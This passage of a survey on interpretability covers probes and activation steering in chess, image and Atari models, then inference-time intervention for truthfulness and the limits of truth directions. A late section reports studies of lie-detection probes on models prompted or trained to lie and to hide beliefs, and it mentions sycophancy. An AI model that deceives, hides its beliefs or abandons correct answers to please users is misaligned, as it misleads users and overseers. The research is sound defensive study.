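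To see whether the network uses this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. Some games began normally and others began after 20 random moves. The 16-layer network's win rates were:

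| Start of game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses in the last column are weak evidence on their own because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of this network's moves were still legal. The gain after random moves is much stronger evidence. The network learned to predict the players' next moves rather than to win, and 20 random moves look like very weak play. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector apparently raised the network's estimate of the players' skill, and it began to predict better moves.

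### Depth in an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) extended the lab's question to image models by asking whether Stable Diffusion represents a scene in three dimensions or only arranges pixels that tend to go together. Stable Diffusion makes an image from a written description by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. They used the first version, which was trained on flat images without depth information, and ran it for 15 steps.

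The researchers generated 1,000 images and removed those that were explicit, visibly distorted, or lacking depth or a clear foreground object, which left 617. A generated scene has no real distances to measure, so they took labels from two other networks. TRACER marks the main object in the foreground, and MiDaS estimates how far away each part of the picture is. The probes therefore learned to match those networks' outputs, including their mistakes.

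The team trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's attention layers at every denoising step. They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. At the last step the average score was 0.85, which for two regions of equal size means that they share 85% of their pixels. Probes on an untrained copy scored at most 0.30. For depth, the average error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best result on the untrained copy.

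Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Perhaps the compressed image already contains the depth, in which case the network need not have worked it out. Chen and colleagues checked by probing the decoder too:

| Probe on | Foreground score, step 5 | Foreground score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
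| Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

At step 5, the probes on Stable Diffusion had already nearly reached their best performance, while the decoder contained almost no useful information. In one example, a probe could outline the foreground object at step 2, when a person sees little but noise in the decoded image. In another, a probe could read the layout of a hotel room at step 5, but MiDaS could not recover it from the decoded image until step 11.

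To test whether the network uses these representations, the researchers shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in an image 512 pixels wide. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, much as Li's team had done in Othello. They did this during the first five steps and left the description and the starting noise unchanged. They ran TRACER on the new image to see where the object had moved.

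Over 1,855 such edits, the median overlap between the intended outline and the new object was 0.69. Without an edit it was 0.46, because an object shifted by about a fifth of the image's width usually still overlaps its old position. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The edits moved things in the intended direction, though less precisely than in Othello. The researchers also added a second object at a chosen distance, and it became blurred or smaller as they increased the distance, but they did this by hand and for only a few images.

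Kim and co-authors had independently used nonlinear probes to find depth represented in a different diffusion network. Chen and colleagues' linear probes suggest that a simpler, linear description is enough, at least in Stable Diffusion.

### Atari simulators

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games by predicting what comes next. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and nearly all of it in the score and the paddle's position. A probe on the raw pixels did almost as well on the score and the paddle but failed on the ball, so of the three, the network had to extract only the ball's position.

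Zhang then shifted the activations along the probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Shifts in random directions might do the same, but Zhang reports no comparison with them and no check that the predicted ball moved to where the shift should have put it. For now, the evidence in this case comes mainly from probing.

### Words arranged on a grid

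In all these studies, the networks learned about their world during training. *ICLR*, short for "In-Context Learning of Representations" (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), examines whether a trained language model can form a new map from its prompt alone. Wattenberg is a co-author, and Andrew Lee is a joint first author.

They took common words with no obvious connection, placed them at random on a grid, and generated a list by walking from word to word at random. Here is an invented grid of the size they used:

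| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | river | chair | math |
| Row 2 | bird | sand | lamp | glove |
| Row 3 | car | drum | water | leaf |
| Row 4 | stone | milk | clock | rope |

A walk might begin "apple bird sand drum water". The next word must be one of the neighbours of "water", which are "lamp", "drum", "leaf" and "clock". The researchers gave the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, only the list and added up the probability it gave to the valid words. If it gave 0.3 to "lamp", 0.3 to "leaf", 0.2 to "drum" and 0.1 to "clock", its accuracy would be 0.9.

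To measure whether the activations had taken on the shape of the grid, they averaged each word's activation over the latest part of the walk and computed the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar activations:

energy = sum over neighbouring words *i* and *j* of ‖**h***ᵢ* − **h***ⱼ*‖²

Suppose each word's activation were its column and row, so that "apple" was (1, 1) and "water" was (3, 3). Each of the grid's 24 neighbouring pairs would be 1 apart, so the energy would be 24. If the same 16 points were assigned to the words at random, the energy would average 128. The energy would be zero if every word had the same activation. To rule that case out, the researchers repeated the measurement with rescaled activations and got similar but noisier results.

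The energy fell as the list grew longer. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the words lay in a rough grid. They got the same result with words arranged in a ring. In early layers "apple" and "orange" stayed close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them.

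The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise sharply. Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect searches for the arrangement with the least energy. They proved that such an arrangement, if it doesn't collapse, would look like a standard mathematical drawing of the grid or ring. The plotted directions matched that drawing closely for the grid and ring (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95) and less closely for a hexagonal pattern (about 0.75). Their explanation describes the result without identifying the mechanism, and a simpler process could also lower the energy. Neighbouring words appear side by side in the list, so an attention head that mixed some of the previous word into the current one would pull their activations together.

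Whether the model uses the map is therefore a separate question. In the example, the researchers would change the two main coordinates of the activation for the final "water" to the average for "apple", leaving everything else unchanged. If the model used the map, it should then predict "river" or "bird". Over 1,000 lists and every possible target word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target in 57% of cases on the grid and 61% on the ring. Changing three coordinates raised the figures to 68% and 77%. Unedited activations gave 17% and 20%, and random vectors did no better. Park and colleagues call this test preliminary and the causal link incomplete.

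The researchers also shuffled the days of the week into a new ring. The two main directions still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order. The researchers did not edit that ring, so its role in those predictions is untested.

### Maps that the model cannot put to other uses

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that similar maps of grid worlds and branching mazes form in transformers that learn to act within a single context. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2. They confirmed that the maps appear in these models but found that language models mostly can't apply them to a new task.

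Their first test varied only the point at which the model had to use the map. The model reliably chose a valid next word when it continued the list directly, but it often failed when the list came in the user's message and it had to answer in its own reply, even though its activations matched the grid at least as well in that case.

In the second test, the researchers added examples of a rule to the end of the list. On the grid above, a rule of "two steps down" would give apple → car and river → drum, and the model should answer "milk" for "sand". Accuracy reached about 40% on the 4×4 grid and was lower in most other conditions. Some models were over 75% accurate when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could learn such rules. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The most capable reasoning models, which write out long intermediate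 steps, did somewhat better but still made many mistakes.

These results are consistent with Park and colleagues' intervention, which tested only the next word. The map influences how the model continues the list but has little effect when the task changes. A causal test on one task therefore doesn't show that the model can use the same representation on other tasks.

### A model that checks its own sums

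Reasoning models often try an answer, judge it, and try again, but what they write doesn't always reflect their internal computation. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), Lee, Sun and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, looked for the judgement in the model's activations. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on a puzzle called CountDown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 28 from 20, 14 and 40 with 40 × 14 / 20.

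After training, the model always wrote its attempts in the same form, with "(not 28)" after a failure and "(this works)" after a success. The researchers took the activation just after each result, where the next token was an opening bracket whichever verdict followed, and trained linear probes to predict the verdict. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. Because the labels came from the model's own verdicts, the probes show that the model represents its verdict before writing it, but not that it has a separate representation of correctness that could contradict what it writes.

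Adding the probe's direction to the activations could change the model's verdict. With a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and wrote that it had succeeded. But the researchers give only a few such examples, and in one of them the model soon went back to searching.

Their main causal evidence comes from attention heads. The model could check a result by comparing it with the target, which is in the prompt. Of 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model reached a correct answer. The researchers then ranked these heads by how strongly they should activate neurons associated with success. Switching off just the top three, all in layer 17, made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 test cases. Switching off the success neurons themselves lowered the model's confidence but usually didn't change its verdict.

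So the heads are necessary for the check, but the researchers don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets of 8 to 17 heads that also worked. The heads may match whole numbers or only individual digits. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* might help to determine which.

The original Qwen model, before the puzzle training, relied on the same 33 heads, though switching off only the three had less effect. In a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then it usually rejected the correct answer at first but later corrected itself. Most questions don't come with the answer in the prompt, so a model would have to check its answers against what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues only speculate that it would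 use similar representations to do so.

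## Inference-time intervention: shifting a model toward truthful answers

A language model that gets a factual question wrong may still have learned the right answer in training. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inference-Time Intervention* using LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion weights. A linear probe on a single attention head could tell true answers from false ones far more often than the model gave true answers. While the model was writing, the researchers then shifted the activations of the heads with the best probes, and its answers became more truthful. They call the method inference-time intervention, or ITI, because it changes the model only while it runs and leaves its weights alone.

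### A test built from misconceptions

Both findings rest on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to prompt popular false answers. GPT-3, for example, warned that cracking your knuckles a lot could cause arthritis and claimed that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Training a model to predict web text rewards it for repeating what people often write, including their mistakes. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods. They expected models that imitate human text better to make more of them, and among the 2021 models they tested, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

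An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether an answer was informative. Their human participant gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% and 21%. People judged these answers, but Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to judge answers, and its judgments matched theirs 90% to 96% of the time. The ITI researchers used automatic judges of this kind.

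The paper's main score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. This product overstates the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative when false answers tend to be informative and true ones evasive. The best GPT-3, for example, gave truthful answers 58% of the time and informative answers 63% of the time, so its score would be 0.58 × 0.63, or about 37%. Only 21% of its answers were both, and another 42% were informative but false.

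TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, but its false options are often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker can rule them out without knowing the answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, estimated that simple rules could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. In reply, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, offered a version with one true and one false option per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, so they had probably not exploited the flaw much. By then the largest models no longer did worst, and the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

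### The gap between activations and answers

Each TruthfulQA question comes with several true and several false reference answers. Li, Patel and colleagues paired every question with each of its answers and ran the 5,918 labelled pairs through LLaMA-7B. They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict the labels. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers. The post announcing the paper compares 83% with 30%, a gap of more than 50 points.

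Both figures compare performance on two different tasks. The probe only has to label a finished answer true or false, and it would be right about 56% of the time if it always chose "false". The model has to write an answer, and nothing guarantees it a score near one half.

The wording of the answers also helps the probe. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measures how well wording alone identifies true answers in the newer two-option version. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones. A classifier using only six such features, including length and hedging, identifies true answers with 68.9% accuracy without the question. In Garg's terms, the floor for a truth probe on these answers is nearer 69% than 50%, though the ITI probes used a different mix of answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The paper also supplies a cleaned set of 476 pairs on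 which the six features do barely better than chance.

A fairer way to measure the gap is to score the same answers using both the model's activations and its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They defined knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, and computed scores from either the model's output probabilities or a linear probe on its activations. Across three models, knowledge measured with the probe was on average 40% higher in relative terms, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

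Some apparent hidden knowledge may come from a badly placed cutoff between "yes" and "no". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered yes every time. A probe on the activations scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. Moving the cutoff on that difference, which requires no access to the activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This was a logic task with one-word answers, and a single cutoff doesn't help a model that writes full sentences. But the result makes the 40-point gap weaker evidence that LLaMA's activations held truths its output did not.

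### Choosing the heads

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head computes 128 numbers per token. The researchers recorded these numbers at the last token of every question–answer pair, trained a separate linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the data, and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did little better than guessing, but a few in each layer were noticeably more accurate.

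They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the best 48. Shifting fewer heads disturbs the model less, and choosing individual heads worked better than shifting every head or choosing whole layers.

The researchers also trained a second probe on the best head, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first probe's. The second probe also beat chance, which showed that truth, as TruthfulQA defines it, isn't confined to one direction in that head. ITI still uses only one direction per head.

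### Which direction to add

For each chosen head, the researchers compared several directions. The first was the probe's weights. The second, which they call the mass mean shift, was the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. The third came from Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and co-authors that needs no labels and looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. The researchers also tried random directions as a control.

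The researchers found the directions on half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Without any shift, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% on the product of its truthfulness and informativeness rates. Shifting along random directions gave 31.2%, Contrast-Consistent Search 33.4%, the probe weights 34.8%, and the mass mean shift 42.3%. The small gain from random directions shows that the mass mean shift's larger gain is not a side effect of disturbing the heads.

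The probe's weights can do much worse as a shift because training chose them only to separate true answers from false ones. Suppose a head's activation has two numbers. The second records how formal an answer is, *f*, and the first is *f* + 1 for true answers and *f* − 1 for false ones. If true and false answers are equally formal on average, the difference between their average activations is (2, 0). The best probe cancels out formality by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every true answer and −1 for every false one, so its weights point along (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) turns a false answer's activation into that of an equally formal true answer, while adding the probe's weights also lowers the second number and so changes the formality, which should stay the same.

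### The formula for one head

If **x** is the output of a chosen head for the current token, ITI replaces it with

new **x** = **x** + α σ **θ**

Here **θ** is the direction, scaled to length 1. The number σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, measured over both true and false answers, so heads whose activations vary more get larger shifts. The strength α is the same for every head. The model then carries on as usual. A matrix Q for each head turns its output into a list as long as the residual stream, and the layer adds up the results:

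**h** + Σ Q(**x** + α σ **θ**)

The sum runs over all the heads in the layer, and **θ** is zero for heads outside the chosen 48. The model repeats this for every token it generates.

Suppose a head's activation has only two numbers, averaging (0.5, 0.3) for true answers and (0.2, −0.1) for false ones. The difference is (0.3, 0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives **θ** = (0.6, 0.8). Let σ be 0.4. If the current token's activation is (0.1, 0.2) and α is 1, the shift is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) and the new activation is (0.34, 0.52). With α = 15, the value the researchers chose for LLaMA-7B, the shift is (3.6, 4.8) and the new activation is (3.7, 5.0).

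That shift has length 6, twelve times the distance between the two averages. Moving a head's output by fifteen standard deviations takes it far outside its normal range, so the concern about activations that never occur in ordinary use fully applies here. The method still works partly because it doesn't directly change the outputs of more than 95% of the heads.

The shift takes almost no computation. It doesn't depend on the text, so within each layer it is one fixed vector, which anyone can store in the model as a constant. The team's code, *honest_llama*, includes a script to do this, along with a 2024 replication on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The stored version differs slightly from the original because it also applies the shift to the prompt's tokens.

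### Gains on TruthfulQA

The researchers also applied ITI to Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat-style models that other groups had made by training LLaMA further. Alpaca learned from examples of instructions and responses, and Vicuna from conversations that users had shared. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
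| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

The abstract of *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that Alpaca's truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, but the share of truthful answers alone also roughly doubled.

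For plain LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better than ITI, and adding ITI on top raised the product by only about two points. ITI did better than fine-tuning the weights on the true answers. The fine-tuned model was nearly as truthful as the one with ITI, but by the figures in the table only about 77% of its answers were informative, against about 89% with ITI. The reasons to prefer ITI to prompting are therefore that it takes little computation to run and that it gave larger gains on Alpaca and Vicuna, though the paper doesn't compare it with example prompts on those two models. Anthropic later tested several methods for making models honest and catching their lies, and found that truth probes and honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

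For the LLaMA rows, ITI used only 5% of the questions to find the heads and directions. That is about 40 questions, or roughly 300 labelled answers at about seven reference answers each. ITI did about as well with this set as with half of the benchmark, which gave a score of 42.3%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a model more truthful, needs far more labelled data.

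Some of the gain may come from learning which kinds of answers score well on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that putting examples from it in the prompt would overstate how truthful a model is elsewhere. ITI takes its directions from TruthfulQA answers, and though the researchers tested it on different questions, the same three people wrote all 817. The comparison between ITI and the example prompts is fair because both had this advantage, but neither score is comparable to that of a model tested as the benchmark's designers intended.

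The multiple-choice results are another reason for caution. This test measures whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than each false one, and ITI moved LLaMA's score from 25.7% to 25.9%. ITI changed what LLaMA wrote much more than how it ranked answers written by others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply gives the model access to the truth.

### Truthful or helpful

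The researchers varied the strength α and the number of heads on a small sample of questions. As the strength increased, the product of the shares of truthful and informative answers rose up to a point and then fell. A strongly shifted model gives answers such as "I have no comment", which are truthful but uninformative. At the chosen setting, Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to about 84%.

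Anyone who uses the method has to balance truthfulness against helpfulness, and the best balance will differ between, say, a medical information service and a brainstorming tool.

A stronger shift also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers measured this by computing the average cross-entropy loss for the next token on a sample of web pages. For LLaMA, the loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 12% to 8%. For Vicuna, the loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, and the typical probability fell from about 7% to 3.5%. This is a substantial side effect for a method that the researchers describe as minimally invasive.

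### Other question sets

To test whether the directions were specific to TruthfulQA, the researchers applied them to LLaMA-7B on three other datasets without adjusting anything. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. Both include only correct answers, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a convincing false answer to each question and tested whether LLaMA preferred the true one. The third dataset, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

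Accuracy rose from about 47% to 51% on Natural Questions, from about 90% to 91% on TriviaQA and from about 36% to 40% on MMLU. The gains are small, but a direction that encoded only the phrasing of TruthfulQA's answers would probably not have helped with exam questions. All three benchmarks test whether a model recognizes a correct answer to a factual question. They don't show whether its own longer answers would contain fewer errors, and the researchers list real conversations as a next step. Others have since applied the method to different behaviours. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used probes and steering on single heads to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user expresses doubt.

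### What the results imply about knowledge

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and the results have not been shown to hold for the systems people use now. The researchers use "truth" in the narrow sense of avoiding common misconceptions, and they stress that ITI is far from enough to guarantee truthful answers. They conclude that language models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true", but do not claim to have shown that LLaMA knows the answers it gets wrong. In 2021, Lin and colleagues had cautioned that interpretability research was not advanced enough to settle systematically whether a model "really 'knows' an answer".

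Li made a bolder claim in the announcement. He wrote that the work shows language models have a good grasp of real-world truth from their training text, and he linked this to Othello-GPT. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because researchers can check the exact consequences of editing an Othello board, but the only consequence they can check after a shift toward truth is a higher score.

The results could also come from pushing the model toward careful, sceptical writing. TruthfulQA's true answers rest on sources such as Wikipedia, and its false ones repeat popular beliefs, so a model could separate them by telling careful writing from folklore, without any general estimate of whether a claim is true. Pushing it toward the careful style would then make it more truthful on these questions. The gains on exam questions count somewhat against this explanation, but a model that imitates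 careful writers might do slightly better on exams too.

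## How far truth directions and activation shifts carry over

ITI is based on the assumptions that a model encodes truth along the same direction across different kinds of statements, and that shifting activations along a fixed direction reliably controls what the model writes. Later work supports a shared truth direction for simple factual statements, though probes for it often fail on unfamiliar material. The evidence that shifting activations gives reliable control is weaker.

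### The word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth probe on true and false statements that contained no negations. The probe stopped working when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements, which reverses their truth. They concluded that it had learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that a probe might detect close association, for example, instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, but "Paris is in France" is true while "Paris is not in France" is false. Probability could mislead a probe in the same way. For LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a statement placing a city in a country correlated with its truth at 0.85, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. A probe that detected likely text would therefore do well on the plain statements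 and badly on the negated ones.

To separate truth from such features, Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements on different topics, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained linear probes on one set and tested them on others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes transferred less well in the smallest model, the size used in ITI's main experiments.

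They also shifted activations to make a model treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-weight model, shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, scored 0.85. Shifting along the weights of a standard linear probe trained on the same data scored 0.33. In ITI, mass mean shift, which also uses the difference between averages, had likewise worked better than probe weights.

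A control experiment weakens this result. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no facts in it, and it scored 0.70. They ran this test on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide, so it cannot fully separate the two. They also concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple statements. This matters for ITI because a common belief is the wrong answer to most TruthfulQA questions.

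### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with a second direction. They approximate the activation for a statement as

**μ** + τ **g** + τ *p* **s**

Here **μ** is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** always points from false to true, while **s** does so for plain statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

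A probe trained only on plain statements finds roughly **g** + **s**, since that is how true and false ones differ. True and false negated statements differ by 2(**g** − **s**), so the probe's scores for them differ by

2(**g** + **s**) · (**g** − **s**) = 2(‖**g**‖² − ‖**s**‖²)

If **g** and **s** have the same length, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If **s** is longer, the probe classifies them backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels **s** and leaves **g**.

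*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a reversal. Probes trained on plain statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. Their performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers. A truth direction can therefore depend on the layer even when accuracy on the training task is nearly the same across layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, which fits the better transfer in larger LLaMA-2 models.

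Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. In LLaMA3-8B, a classifier based on **g** was 93.9% accurate on topics it had not seen, about the same as an ordinary linear probe (94.6%). When the model played roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as an estate agent hiding termites, the classifier was 93.8% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the difference of averages and 79% for the ordinary probe. But the researchers scored only 104 of the 208 role-play replies they generated, keeping those that the first author judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

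### Unfamiliar questions and deliberate lies

Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and found that a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about other topics. Models evidently have features that track truth only within one subject, and a probe trained on a single dataset may pick these up.

ITI trains its probes on a single dataset, TruthfulQA. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also trained probes on TruthfulQA, then tested them on eight other datasets. The probes beat two methods based on the model's own output by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but did about as well as chance on some of the other datasets. This is a more direct problem for ITI than the failure on negation, although the tests measured classification, not the effect of shifting activations,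 and ITI's shift did bring small gains on exam and trivia questions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. It cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well. On this view, ITI's 40 or so questions were enough to find a direction that works on TruthfulQA but came from too narrow a source to isolate a general one.

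Tests of lie detectors have become harder since 2024. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses, which people then reviewed. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. This suggests that some probes had been responding to the instruction to play a role rather than to the answer. The team, which includes Bürger, calls current lie-detection probes "far from reliable", a more cautious verdict than he gave in his 2024 paper.

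Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, both activation probes and a classifier that used output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

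### What TruthfulQA's wording means for ITI's gains

TruthfulQA has two weaknesses, and they affect ITI differently. One is that paraphrased options in the multiple-choice version can give away the answer. If three options claim in different words that carrots improve night vision and the fourth says that they supply vitamin A, the fourth must be right. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the reference answers include many paraphrases because they were meant for judging free-form answers. The paraphrases became a shortcut when people began showing models all the options at once.

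This flaw probably had little effect on ITI's scores. The original multiple-choice test scores each answer separately, so the options never appear side by side, and ITI's large gains were on answers the model wrote itself.

The other weakness, that true and false answers are worded differently, is more serious because ITI learns its directions from those answers. True answers open with a negation about four times as often as false ones, so part of the difference between the average activations may encode denial. Pushing a model toward denial would raise its score on questions about popular myths, where "no" is often right. Testing on different questions does not rule this out, because the whole benchmark has the same pattern. Comparing with random directions does not rule it out either, because those would not encode denial. A better check would be to compute the directions from the 476 pairs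 in *Judging by the Cover*, where wording barely predicts which answer is true, and see how much of the gain remains.

Researchers still use TruthfulQA to test steering. *Steer2Edit* (2026) measures truthfulness by whether Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B give a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Comparing only two answers avoids the odd-one-out shortcut, but the answers can still differ in wording.

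### Steering that goes the wrong way

ITI's gains are averages over many questions, so the shift could still have turned some true answers into false ones. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of two-option questions, including TruthfulQA and tests for flattery and various personas.

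For each dataset they averaged the difference in activations between the answer that showed the target behaviour and the one that didn't. They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer, multiplied by seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and for each input recorded the margin by which the model scored the target answer above the other. The slope of the line through these margins is the input's steerability. If the margin rises from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the behaviour.

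Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was labelled A or B. The researchers had balanced these labels in the data they used to compute the vectors, so label imbalance did not cause this bias. Much of the remaining variation had no clear cause.

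Steering vectors that worked under one prompt usually worked under another. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability with and without extra instructions in the prompt was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred less well between prompts that made the unsteered model behave differently. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not already show.

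*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two behaviours form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. In the data from Tan and colleagues, the average difference may often have combined examples that have little in common. These results do not directly measure the reliability of ITI, which shifts selected attention heads rather than the whole residual stream, but ITI also relies on a single average direction in each head.

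### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

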